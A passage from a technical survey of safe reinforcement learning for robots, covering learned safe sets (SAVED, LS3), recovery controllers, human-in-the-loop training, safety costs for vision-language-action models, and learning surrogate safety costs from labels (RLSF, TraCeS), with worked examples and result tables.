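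The dynamics model also covered only the positions of the instruments. It left out the thread and the forces on it, so the planner could not limit tension. The completion cost left out the thread too. It recorded only whether the instrument had reached the right place, which can happen without tying anything. The tube around the demonstrations made up for this by forcing the arm to keep making a wrapping motion, so the constraint in this experiment was partly a safety limit and partly a description of the task.

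### A shortcut through a figure of eight

In another experiment, the same robot had to trace a figure of eight, and the tube did not fully describe the task. The path crosses itself in the middle, and SAVED found a shortcut there. When the instrument first reached the crossing, it could turn directly onto the last part of the path and go to the goal, skipping a loop.

The shortcut satisfied every condition the researchers had written down, since the instrument stayed inside the tube and reached the goal sooner. Suppose a demonstration takes 80 steps and passes through the crossing at steps 20 and 60. The crossing then has two recorded costs-to-go, 60 and 20, but the state contains only the instrument's position, not how much of the figure it has traced. Better learning would not solve this problem, because even the exact method stores the minimum, 20, and would take the same shortcut.

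The researchers split the figure into segments that don't cross themselves and trained a controller for each one. At run time, the second controller took over when the first had reached its goal, and the robot traced the complete figure. Adding a progress counter to the state would also work, because the first and second visits to the crossing would then count as different states. Both solutions require someone to notice the shortcut first. It is easy to see on a figure of eight, but on a task where it is harder to spot, a user who looked only at the completion mark and the falling cost would conclude that training was going well.

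### How much the settings matter

Thananjeyan and colleagues varied SAVED's settings on the navigation task with an obstacle and found the method fairly sensitive to α. When α was small, the controller barely explored, so it collected little data near the goal and its dynamics model stayed poor there. When α was large, the controller entered states early in training from which it could not reliably complete the task.

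Random disturbances make a small α even more restrictive, because *every* simulation of a plan has to end inside the safe set. If each simulation has a 90% chance of doing so, a plan with 20 simulations passes only about 12% of the time. The right α depends on how noisy the machine is and on the scale of the state variables. In the published experiments, the researchers tuned α for each task, using values from 0.05 to 15.

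Lowering β led to more collisions. At β = 0, the planner never rejects a plan for breaking a constraint, and most runs ended in a collision or some other failure. The safe demonstrations and the safe set alone weren't enough to keep the mass from colliding.

A high β also has a drawback, because the controller needs some variety in its data to learn the dynamics. On the surgical robot, the researchers found it useful to allow some risk, since few plans were certain to stay inside such a narrow tube. This risk is reasonable in a laboratory, where leaving the tube ends a run, but it would be harder to justify if leaving the tube could injure a blood vessel.

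SAVED was less sensitive to the demonstrations. It still completed the task consistently with 20 demonstrations instead of 50, though training was steadier with more. Slower demonstrations also caused some instability but did not prevent it from learning. All these demonstrations were successful and safe, however, so the experiments did not test what happens when some are unsafe.

### Which guarantees no longer hold

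SAVED does not guarantee that the planner always has a valid plan, that the machine never breaks a constraint, or that the cost never rises from one run to the next, although the safe set guarantees all three when the dynamics are known exactly.

The proof that a valid plan always exists assumed that the robot arrives exactly where the plan predicted, and that the plan ends at a state with a recorded action known to work. SAVED's plans end within α of a recorded state, and the action recorded there may have a different effect at the plan's endpoint. On the grid, an α of 1 puts (1,0) in the safe set because it is next to (0,0). The recorded action at (0,0) is "up", which also happens to be safe at (1,0). But if the nearest recording were from the straight run, the action would be "right", and the robot would drive onto the laptop.

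Even with an α of zero, random disturbances would invalidate the proof, as they do for the exact method.

The guarantee on cost fails because the learned cost-to-go is an estimate, while the exact method uses a cost that an earlier run achieved. If the network estimates the remaining cost from an unfamiliar state as 5 and the true cost is 15, the planner will favour that state and may do worse than on its previous run. New data can correct the error, but only after the robot has visited that state. Deleting old successes from the safe set weakens the guarantee further, because the planner may no longer be able to follow the best earlier route.

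Thananjeyan (2022) acknowledges in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* that practical problems require a continuous version of the safe set, and that using one gives up the theoretical guarantees. The original SAVED paper leaves guarantees of convergence and safety to future research.

### What a β of 0.8 limits

A β of 0.8 limits the share of simulated breaches in a single plan. It does not guarantee that at most one real run in five will contain a breach. The risk of a real run can be much higher or lower, for several reasons.

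The first is replanning, which makes the same β compatible with very different breach rates over a whole run. Suppose the dynamics model is perfect and every 10-step plan has a risk of exactly 20%. If the risk is spread evenly, at about 2.2% per step, 39% of 22-step runs contain a breach. If the danger always lies in the next step, over 99% do. If it always lies near the end of the plan and the robot replans in time to avoid it, none do.

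Minimising cost can also push a planner to use all the risk it is allowed. *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (2014) illustrates this with a model of a voltage converter with known dynamics. The controller had to keep a variable below a limit at the next step with at least 80% probability. In 10,000 simulations, it exceeded the limit an average of 20% of the time over the first six steps, the most the constraint allowed. An earlier, more cautious method exceeded it 14.4% of the time and had a higher cost, while a robust controller never exceeded it.

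Control theorists can sometimes prove that a constraint on plans also holds in real behaviour, but they need more structure than SAVED has. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) calls it "not obvious" that such constraints still hold when the controller keeps replanning, but proves that they do for a class of linear systems. The proof splits the state into a planned part and a random part that the controller cannot affect. A neural network model of a nonlinear machine generally doesn't allow this split.

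*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) also proves a limit for real behaviour, but it requires a more complicated design for the set in which plans must end and more computation at each step. In a comparison over 5,000 random disturbance sequences, one competing method violated its chance constraint so often that the paper dismisses the method's low cost as meaningless.

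What the limit applies to also matters. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) checks plans against sampled disturbances, much as SAVED checks them against simulations, and bounds the expected fraction of time that the system violates its constraints. If that fraction is 1% and runs last 1,000 steps, there could be ten unsafe steps in every run, or one run in a hundred that is unsafe throughout. Which case is worse probably differs between surgery and electrical engineering.

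Another source of error is the small number of simulations. With 20 simulations and a β of 0.8, a plan whose true risk is 30% still passes about 24% of the time. Even with a β of 1, which allows no breaches, a plan with a true risk of 5% passes about 36% of the time. The planner makes this worse by comparing many plans and choosing the one with the lowest cost. If cutting a corner saves time, the chosen plan will often be a risky one that passed its simulations by chance.

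More simulations would reduce this error, but they can't correct a mistake in the model. Suppose all five networks predict that the instrument will stay 2 mm inside the tube, but slack in the cables carries it 3 mm further out than predicted. Every real run that follows the plan will then break the constraint, even though every simulation is safe. The networks are most likely to make such errors in states with few recordings, which are the states a controller enters when it looks for a faster route.

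Extra simulations also take time, and planning at every step already makes high-frequency control difficult for SAVED. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest training a separate controller to copy the planner's choices. Checking whether a state is in the safe set also takes time proportional to the number of stored states, which grows as successes accumulate. The states in these experiments had fewer than 17 numbers, and distance was a workable measure of similarity between them. A camera image has many thousands of numbers, and two images can be close pixel by pixel even if the robot could finish safely from only one of the situations they show.

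## Extending the approach to new goals, camera images and real robots

SAVED requires nearly identical starting positions, a fixed goal, a state described by a few numbers, and a user-written test for constraint violations. Between 2020 and 2022, several of the same researchers relaxed these requirements one at a time. Each new method kept some of the old assumptions, and some needed recordings of the constraint violations they were meant to avoid.

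### New starts and new goals

*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) lets both the start and the goal change during learning. To do this, it again assumes that the dynamics are known, including the distribution of the disturbances, which must be bounded.

The controller adds new starts by working outwards from the safe set. It begins in a state from which it can already finish and plans a short excursion towards the start the user wants. The excursion must end back in the safe set under every possible disturbance. The last few states of such an excursion can serve as starts, because the planner can get from them to the safe set within its horizon. On the grid, a one-step planner given only the eight-move route can go right from (0,0) to (1,0) and then back. After that it can also start at (1,0), and further excursions can begin there once a run from (1,0) has succeeded.

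When the goal changes, the controller can reuse the beginnings of old runs. If the goal moves to (2,2), the first four moves of the demonstration count as a complete successful run, and the recorded cost-to-go from (0,0) drops from 8 to 4. If it moves to (2,1), which the demonstration never visits, the recording doesn't help until the controller has expanded outwards from the new goal far enough to meet states on the old route.

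The proofs extend the earlier guarantees to nonlinear systems with random disturbances, though the cost that never rises is now the expected cost from a given start. The implementation only approximates this, because it uses the states visited in five runs per round in place of all the states the disturbances could have produced. An unusual disturbance can therefore still take the system to an unexpected state.

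In the main test of changing starts, a simulated point mass had to get past an obstacle to a goal. The researchers supplied 100 slow demonstrations from 25 units away and asked for a start 70 units away, which they chose because the controller could not manage it from those demonstrations alone. After 20 rounds, the controller started there and finished in 29.4 steps on average. SAVED's best run took 21 steps, but SAVED had 100 demonstrations from the distant start itself. From a second distant start, the new method averaged 22.4 steps, against a best of 23 for SAVED. The controller never broke a constraint while expanding towards either start.

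The excursions have to be reversible, which rules out some starting points from which the controller could complete the task. For example, a cart that can roll down a ramp but not climb it could finish from the top, but the method would never learn this from a demonstration that began halfway down. The user also still has to supply the constraints, so the method prevents only violations the user has described.

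### A second controller for getting out of trouble

Where nobody can write the constraints down, a learner can infer them from recordings of breaches. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one controller to do the task and another to get the machine out of danger. A neural network called a *safety critic* decides which of them acts. For state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, it estimates

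$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $c$ is 1 in a state that breaks a constraint and 0 elsewhere, and a breach ends the run. This is the probability of a future breach, except that later breaches count for less. If the estimate for the task controller's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery controller acts instead.

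Suppose the robot on the grid is at (1,0) and the task controller proposes moving right, onto the laptop. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ the score is 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0.3, so the recovery controller takes over and moves up to (1,1). The algorithm then stores this step in the task controller's data as if "right" had led to (1,1), because that is where the robot ends up when the task controller proposes "right". When the researchers left this relabelling out, the system rarely completed its task.

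The discount also limits how early the warning can come. At the same settings, which the researchers used in one navigation task, a breach that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.33 and triggers recovery, but one six steps away scores 0.26 and does not. A vehicle that takes six steps to stop would therefore get the warning too late. A higher $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives an earlier warning, but the researchers found that the critic can no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones if the value is too high.

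The critic learns from breaches caused on purpose. For a task in which a simulated robot lifts one block out of a group without toppling the rest, the researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were breaches. Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 steps. The researchers compared it with five earlier safe learning methods, most of which train a single controller on both reward and risk. They added 1 to each method's successes and breaches, then divided the first by the second. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times in three training runs on the da Vinci robot.

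A ratio does not show the absolute number of breaches, since 100 successes with 9 breaches score the same as 1,009 successes with 99. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot the counts separately, and Recovery RL was generally among the safest methods. They then examine when its remaining breaches happened. In the block task, at least 95% came after the recovery controller had taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery controller failed to prevent the breach. On the physical robot, every breach came while the task controller was still in charge, because the critic had not detected the danger. The researchers suggest that the critic's warning could be used to call a human supervisor when recovery is difficult, which would help with failed recoveries but not with dangers the critic misses.

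Breaches were also less clearly defined on the real robot. In simulation, a block counted as toppled once it had tilted by at least 15 degrees. On the da Vinci, a separate neural network used the robot's readings and joint positions to detect collisions. If it missed one, the critic would be trained to rate the action as safe.

### Safe sets for camera images

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combined recorded breaches with SAVED's safe set and applied both to camera images. One neural network compresses each 64 × 64 colour image from 12,288 numbers to 32, and another predicts how those 32 numbers change after an action. Other networks use the compressed state to estimate the cost-to-go, whether the robot has reached the goal, whether it has broken a constraint and whether it is in the safe set.

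The last of these replaces SAVED's distance rule. It is a classifier, trained to separate states on successful runs from all other states. A simple version would treat a perfectly good state as unsafe if the only run through it failed later for an unrelated reason. The training target for state $s_t$ is therefore

$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}[s_t\text{ lies on a successful run}],\ \gamma_S\,f(s_{t+1})\big),$$

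where $f$ is the classifier's own score. With $\gamma_S=0.9$, a state on a failed run still gets a target of 0.9 if the next state has a score of 1. Without this correction, the method did much worse on the hardest simulated task, which involved pushing three blocks in turn.

Like SAVED, the planner requires its plans to end in the safe set, but it can relax this requirement. A plan's final state normally needs a score of at least 0.8. If no candidate plan qualifies, the planner multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, so after three failures it accepts 0.41. The robot therefore always has an action to carry out, even when no plan leads back to familiar states.

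The check for breaches is also weaker. No user can write a collision test for 32 learned numbers, so the constraint classifier has to learn one from examples. For the simulated navigation task, the researchers recorded 50 successful demonstrations and 50 runs into the obstacle. The planner allowed a 20% risk at each predicted state, whereas SAVED limited the risk of the whole plan. If the risks were independent, a plan with four predicted states at 20% each would have a 59% chance of a breach.

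Each cell in the table gives the success rate followed by the breach rate over all of training, averaged over ten repetitions. SACfD is one of the reinforcement learning methods from the SAVED experiments.

| Task | LS3 | LS3 without the safe set | SACfD | SACfD with Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8%, 0.5% | 81.8%, 1.9% | 0%, 0.6% | 0%, 0.1% |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 87.0%, 10.2% | 73.6%, 24.7% | 50.2%, 14.6% | 47.3%, 14.2% |
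| Pushing three blocks | 64.8%, 10.7% | 36.6%, 12.2% | 42.5%, 3.3% | 46.6%, 5.4% |

The safe set improved safety as well as success. Removing it more than doubled the breach rate on the reaching task. On the pushing task, however, LS3 broke constraints about three times as often as SACfD. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that SACfD broke fewer constraints only because it failed at the task more often and so spent less time near danger. That can't be the whole explanation, since SACfD had about 13 successes for every breach and LS3 had about 6.

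In a physical test, the da Vinci robot had to guide one end of a cable to a target without letting the cable or the arm touch an obstacle. From 420 demonstrations, LS3 learned to finish the task faster than the demonstrator. SACfD, with or without Recovery RL, did not learn the task and broke the constraint more often than LS3. The software recognised the goal and the obstacle by colour. This is easy on a laboratory bench with a green target and a blue obstacle, but it would be much harder inside a patient.

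### Demonstrations without a planner

SAVED, ABC-LMPC and LS3 all plan with a dynamics model and a safe set. *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues, 2022) introduces MCAC, which uses neither. MCAC changes one line in an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, which trains a controller (the actor) to choose actions that a second network (the critic) predicts will earn a high total reward.

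The critic usually learns from a temporal-difference estimate, like SAVED's cost-to-go network, so when the only reward is for finishing, information about the goal travels back along the demonstration one step at a time. MCAC compares this estimate with the total that the recorded run actually went on to earn, and trains the critic on whichever is larger:

$$Q^{\text{target}}(s_t,a_t)=\max\Big[\,r_t+\gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\ \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big].$$

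If a run stops at the time limit, the second total assumes that its last reward repeats forever. With a reward of −1 per move and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that never reaches the goal earns −100, while the eight-move demonstration earns about −7.7. The critic can learn at once that the demonstrated first move is much better than wandering. When the robot later finds a six-move route, worth about −5.9, the ordinary estimate can rise above −7.7, and the demonstration no longer matters.

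Wilcox and colleagues tested MCAC in five simulated tasks, repeating each ten times. Without it, two standard algorithms made no progress in navigation and block lifting, even with the demonstrations in their training data. With MCAC, both algorithms learned faster in all five tasks and eventually matched or outperformed the demonstrations. MCAC can hurt performance when rewards are dense, because it makes the critic overestimate future rewards.

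That optimism also affects safety, because MCAC learns from successes faster than from collisions. The navigation task handles constraint violations only by giving a reward of −100 for a collision and ending the run. A success immediately raises the targets for all the steps that led to it. After a collision, the recorded total reward is very low, so the algorithm uses the ordinary estimate instead, and the penalty reaches earlier steps only gradually. The main comparisons are learning curves without a separate count of collisions, so they do not show how many occurred during the faster learning.

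### Human corrections on real robots

Since 2024, some of the strongest results on physical robots have come from letting a person intervene during training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches the robot practise and can take over at any time. The algorithm trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and the operator's corrections, using a task-specific reward. On a few representative tasks, the success rate rose to 100% and the intervention rate fell to zero. The paper compares HIL-SERL with a version of DAgger that received the same amount of human data, and its central claim is that HIL-SERL outperforms such imitation methods.

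The curves behind these figures are running averages over 20 runs. Even if all 20 runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

An attentive operator can prevent a breach during training by taking over in time. But then only the operator knows what counts as a breach, and the recording doesn't show whether they took over because the robot was about to crush something or because it was being slow. After training there may be nobody to take over, so safety depends on what the controller learned from the corrections.

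Later work keeps the same basic measurements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares four methods on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling deformable objects. Training starts from 20 successful demonstrations per task and continues with corrections given through a hand-held controller. The paper reports the robot's success rate without help, the share of steps under human control and the length of a run. None of these measures counts breaches. The share of steps under human control is a poor substitute because it also falls when an operator becomes more tolerant of near misses.

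Corrections also make credit assignment harder. Suppose a robot starts to crush a cup, the operator pulls the gripper back, and the robot then puts the cup on the shelf. The run counts as a success, so a method that treats all its steps alike will give the squeeze some of the credit. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for this uniform treatment.

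### Large models that learn from experience

Researchers now use the same techniques to train *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several ways to fine-tune these models with human input. For example, ConRFT combines behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, and HAPO uses human interventions to steer the model away from unsatisfactory motions.

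The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied the idea on a large scale. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, RECAP, which begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. A robot then practises a particular task. Somebody labels the outcome of each run, and an expert may step in to correct mistakes.

RECAP first trains a value function on all the data to predict how many steps remain until success. It uses this to calculate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function had predicted:

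$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})\Big]-V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If the robot expects to need 60 more steps, and ten steps later expects to need 40, the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = 10. The algorithm converts the advantage into a simple good-or-bad label and trains the controller on all the data, with the label as an extra input. At run time, the robot asks the controller for the kind of action that had a good label.

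This makes better use of uneven data than SPRINQL's grading of whole runs. RECAP can label the clumsy part of an expert's run as bad and the skilful part of a novice's run as good, and learn from both. However, the score measures progress towards success, so an arm that saves ten steps by swinging close to somebody's face also has an advantage of 10. Training will favour that movement unless the outcome label or a correction reflects the near miss. The person who labels the outcomes therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, whether such a breach counts.

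Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These tests are much longer and messier than a test of 20 knot-tying attempts.

A faster robot also has more opportunities to do damage. Suppose it used to make 10 attempts an hour with a 20% failure rate and now makes 20 with a 10% failure rate. It still fails twice an hour, so if a fixed share of failures breaks something, the breakages per hour stay the same. Even 13 hours of making espresso without an accident would be compatible with a true rate of about one accident every four hours.

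### Safety costs for vision-language-action models

Methods that give these models a safety cost as well as a reward are usually compared with SafeVLA. *VLSA* (2025) describes SafeVLA as using reinforcement learning to build constraints into training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) says that current methods mostly penalise the expected total safety cost, using the self-adjusting penalty from constrained Markov decision processes. This makes violations less likely on average but doesn't rule them out in a particular run. *ShieldVLA* reports that these methods often either still violate constraints or become too cautious.

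*VLSA* makes the more basic objection that training leaves no explicit mechanism to stop an unsafe action while the robot is working. It instead adds a constraint layer at run time, without retraining. It is the only current approach here that aims to block a breach at the moment of action. Someone must state the constraint in advance, and the robot must locate the hazard correctly for the constraint to apply in the right place.

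*SafeDojo* (2026) does some of the learning in a *world model*, a network that predicts future video from the robot's actions. It also predicts future safety cost, so training can reduce that cost before a real robot tries the action. Like SAVED's simulated plans, these predictions depend on what the training data covers.

*ShieldVLA* is closer to Recovery RL. Its critic estimates from images whether the robot can still stay out of unsafe states. Training maximises the task reward in states where it can, and concentrates on recovery near the boundary of those states. Over five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, its reported safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. These figures come from a competitor of SafeVLA, and a 57% reduction still leaves a good deal of unsafe behaviour. The appearance of *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026),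 a benchmark for the gap between success and safety in these models, suggests that researchers no longer take a high success rate as evidence of safety.

To avoid labelling every image by hand, *ShieldVLA* uses a vision-language model to score scenes against a written rubric, and the critic learns from those scores. What counts as a breach therefore depends on both the rubric and how the model interprets each image. If the rubric doesn't cover a laptop on the floor, or the model mistakes the laptop for a doormat, the critic will learn that the robot can drive over it.

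## Learning a safety cost from rejections and stops

A supervisor can reject a run or press a stop button without writing a rubric. But a rejection covers a whole run, and an algorithm for constrained problems needs a safety cost at every step. One way to provide it is to learn a *surrogate cost*, a per-step cost used in place of the safety cost nobody measured. To do this, the algorithm has to estimate how much each step contributed to a run's rejection.

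### Blaming every step

The simplest approach is to treat all of them as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues do this in RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), which assumes that each state-action pair is either safe or unsafe and that the user knows the budget. The algorithm repeatedly collects runs with its current controller, gets labels for some of them, fits a cost to the labels, and uses that cost to improve the controller.

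Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so its estimated probability of being safe is the product of the values of $p$ along it. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, would fit these products to the labels. But the product is tiny for a long segment, about 10⁻⁴⁶ for 1,000 steps that each have a $p$ of 0.9. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this product directly, the gradients exploded or vanished.

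They therefore replaced the loss for an unsafe segment, $-\log(1-\prod p)$, with $-\sum\log(1-p)$. This is what the loss would be if every step in the segment were unsafe. Training then becomes ordinary classification, in which each step has the same label as its segment. If a state and action appear together $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, their part of the loss is

$$-g\log p-b\log(1-p).$$

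Setting the derivative to zero gives $g/p=b/(1-p)$, and so

$$p=\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

RLSF sets the safety cost to 1 if $p$ is below ½ and to 0 otherwise, which is in effect a majority vote among the labels.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so $g$ is 0 and the step always gets a cost of 1. However, RLSF can misclassify a safe step if most of the segments containing it are unsafe. If a safe step appears in 30 unsafe segments and 10 safe ones, $p$ is 10/40 = 0.25 and RLSF classifies it as unsafe, even though one correct "safe" label is enough to show that it is safe.

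This can easily happen on the grid. Suppose every recorded run starts by moving right to (1,0). Three in four runs then continue over the laptop, and the rest go up and around it. With one label per run, the harmless opening move gets three unsafe labels for every safe one, so a majority vote marks it unsafe.

As the controller improves, more of its runs are safe and the vote can change. But a controller that has learned to avoid a safe state no longer collects labels there, so the mistake can persist. The opposite mistake, treating an unsafe state as safe, tends to correct itself because the controller keeps visiting the state and getting rejections. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this imbalance helps explain why controllers became too cautious when RLSF kept only about two rounds of feedback. They also tried raising the budget to offset the excess cost, which improved performance on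 one task. But this is only certain to be safe if the increase is no larger than the excess, and the user doesn't know how large the excess is.

### How many labels RLSF needs

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks and three driving scenarios, using a script to generate the labels from the true safety cost. Their benchmark was PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that uses the true cost and adjusts the penalty for breaches until the controller meets the budget. They also compared RLSF with two methods that imitate accepted runs and avoid rejected ones. These two methods had labels for every run, on the order of 10,000, while RLSF used about 650 to 7,900 labelled runs.

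In seven of the tasks, RLSF got a single label per run. In one of these, HalfCheetah with a speed limit, RLSF earned a reward of 2,113 and broke the limit on 0.06% of steps. One of the imitation methods earned 3,032 but broke the limit 59% of the time. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,787 and broke the limit on 0.42% of steps. RLSF came within about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's best run in seven of all 11 tasks.

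The other four tasks contain small obstacles, comparable in size to a laptop on the floor, that the robot touches only briefly. Whole-run labels were too coarse for these obstacles, so RLSF needed a label for every step. In the Point Goal task, it used 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. A person labelling one step per second without sleeping would need 91 days. The driving scenarios also used single-step labels, because the untrained controller drove so badly that almost every longer segment would have been unsafe.

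This expense is easier to justify if the learned cost can be reused. The researchers used the cost learned with a simple robot to train a robot that is harder to control, without new labels. On the obstacle task, with a budget of 40, the second robot earned 1.20 with a safety cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41 when it trained on the true cost. This partly supports the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that learned safety costs transfer well, although only the robot changed here and the task stayed the same.

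### When the learned cost guarantees safety

Chirra and colleagues prove that any controller within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The vote gives every unsafe step a cost of 1, and may give some safe steps the same cost, so the learned total is never lower than the true total.

This holds only if every combination of state and action appears in the labelled data. If a combination never appears, $g$ and $b$ are both 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The neural network still outputs a number, but the proof does not guarantee that it is right. On the grid, nobody can be sure what cost the network will give the laptop's cell until a labelled run has entered it. With continuous states and actions, no finite data set can meet the condition.

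The labels also have to be correct. Scattered errors do little harm if the evaluator catches an unsafe step more than half the time, because the majority label decides how the step is classified. Consistent errors are worse. If the evaluator thinks it is fine to drive over laptops, it will label every such step safe, and more labels will only make the network more confident in that mistake.

The proof also assumes that the classifier reaches the exact optimum for each combination separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a few unsafe steps surrounded by thousands of safe ones can end up with a $p$ above ½.

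Finally, training doesn't ensure that the controller stays within the learned budget. In the Point Circle task the budget was zero, but RLSF's controllers broke the limit on 1.9% of steps, or about 9 or 10 times per run. PPO-Lagrangian broke it about twice per run even though it was given the true cost, so errors in the learned cost probably don't explain all of RLSF's violations.

The theorem is still useful because it shows that, when its assumptions hold, RLSF errs only by making the controller too cautious.

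### Splitting the probability of no breach

RLSF's cost depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express a rule such as "at most ten seconds out of lane" without a budget from the user, who may not know the right number. Low and colleagues designed TraCeS for users who know neither the cost nor the budget and can only say whether a run has been acceptable so far.

TraCeS trains a neural network that reads a run step by step and keeps a summary of the steps so far. Let $q_t$ be the network's estimate of the probability that the run is still acceptable after step $t$. The *credit* for a step is the ratio of this probability to the previous one, $q_t/q_{t-1}$, so the probability for the whole run is the product of its credits. The network can only output credits between 0 and 1, since a breach can't be undone. TraCeS fits the network to the labelled prefixes by maximum likelihood.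 To keep long products from vanishing, it adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and it keeps each logarithm from falling below −7.

The surrogate cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its credit. Take a run of four steps:

| Step | Credit | Probability still acceptable | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.291 | 1.20 |
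| 4 | 0.99 | 0.288 | 0.01 |

The total is 1.24, and 97% of it comes from step 3. Step 4 adds almost nothing, even though the run has probably already failed by then.

The user specifies the share of runs that should be acceptable, say $d$ = 90%. The average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[q_T]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log q_T].$$

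If the right-hand side is at least $\log d$, the average predicted probability is at least $d$. Changing the sign turns this condition into an ordinary budget, in which the average surrogate cost per run must be at most $-\log d$, or 0.105 for $d = 0.9$. PPO-Lagrangian can then train the controller as it would with a measured cost.

The run in the table costs almost 12 times the average allowance, so if all other runs cost nothing, about one run in 12 can be this bad. The average predicted acceptance is then 94%, which is stricter than the 90% the user asked for. The constraint becomes stricter still when the network is more certain. If it gives bad runs an acceptance probability of 0.001, each costs 6.9, so only one run in 66 can be bad and the average predicted acceptance rises to 98.5%.

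These percentages are the network's predictions, though. If the network gives a drive over the laptop a probability of 0.99, the surrogate cost is only 0.01, and the controller can drive over the laptop every time. For continuing tasks, Low and colleagues also discount later surrogate costs. The discounted total can meet the budget even when the full total exceeds it, so the inequality no longer guarantees the acceptance rate.

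Because credits depend on the summary, the same action can have different costs at different points in a run. Another second out of lane may be harmless after two seconds but unacceptable after ten. The controller needs the summary to distinguish these cases, so TraCeS adds it as an input.

### TraCeS against its rivals

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25 breaches per run. A script labelled the prefixes of selected runs, every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 in the shorter ones. They compared TraCeS with methods including RLSF, which was given the budget but couldn't run on four of the tasks, and C-T, a simple network that estimates both a cost per step and a budget.

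Each cell shows the reward, the average number of breaches per run and the number of labelled runs, averaged over eight repetitions.

| Task | RLSF | C-T | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9; 1.6; 3,244 | 40.2; 25.3; 12,000 | 43.2; 16.2; 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.3; 33.8; 7,479 | 18.0; 28.2; 12,000 | 17.4; 11.3; 4,005 |
| Ant | 2,221; 5.8; 9,036 | 3,097; 20.3; 6,000 | 2,885; 19.5; 4,657 |
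| HalfCheetah | 2,469; 0.5; 4,349 | 2,624; 99.7; 6,000 | 2,373; 22.4; 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 2,798; 0.3; 15,227 | 2,491; 16.7; 6,000 | 2,211; 24.1; 5,735 |
| CarRun | not supported | 569; 13.3; 6,000 | 568; 23.3; 8,832 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. C-T did so on five, and RLSF on seven of the eight tasks it could run. Even PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, exceeded 25 on five of the 12. Low and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to oscillate around the limit.

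TraCeS was not the best method on every task. On Walker2d, both rivals earned more reward with fewer breaches, although RLSF needed almost three times as many labelled runs. On HalfCheetah, RLSF also earned more reward and was far safer. On PointCircle1, TraCeS earned slightly more reward than RLSF but had ten times as many breaches and used 80% more labelled runs. On CarRun, it earned almost the same reward as C-T but had more breaches and used more labels. TraCeS's advantage is that it performs consistently without being given the budget. A user who knows the budget may be better off with RLSF on some tasks.

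The number of labelled runs also understates the amount of feedback. A 1,000-step run with a label every 20 steps has 50 labels, so the 4,657 runs for Ant had about 233,000. A reviewer could supply all 50 labels for a run by marking when it first became unacceptable. The count also leaves out the labelled runs from an existing data set that TraCeS trained on before it started. On four tasks without this earlier training, TraCeS still kept the average below 25 but earned less reward.

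When the researchers limited TraCeS to 1,000 labelled runs, it again stayed below the budget of 25 breaches on all 12 tasks, though its reward on Walker2d fell to 1,657. When each run had only one label at the end, the sparsest form of feedback, TraCeS exceeded the budget on two of four tasks even with 5,000 labelled runs, averaging 26.6 breaches on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah.

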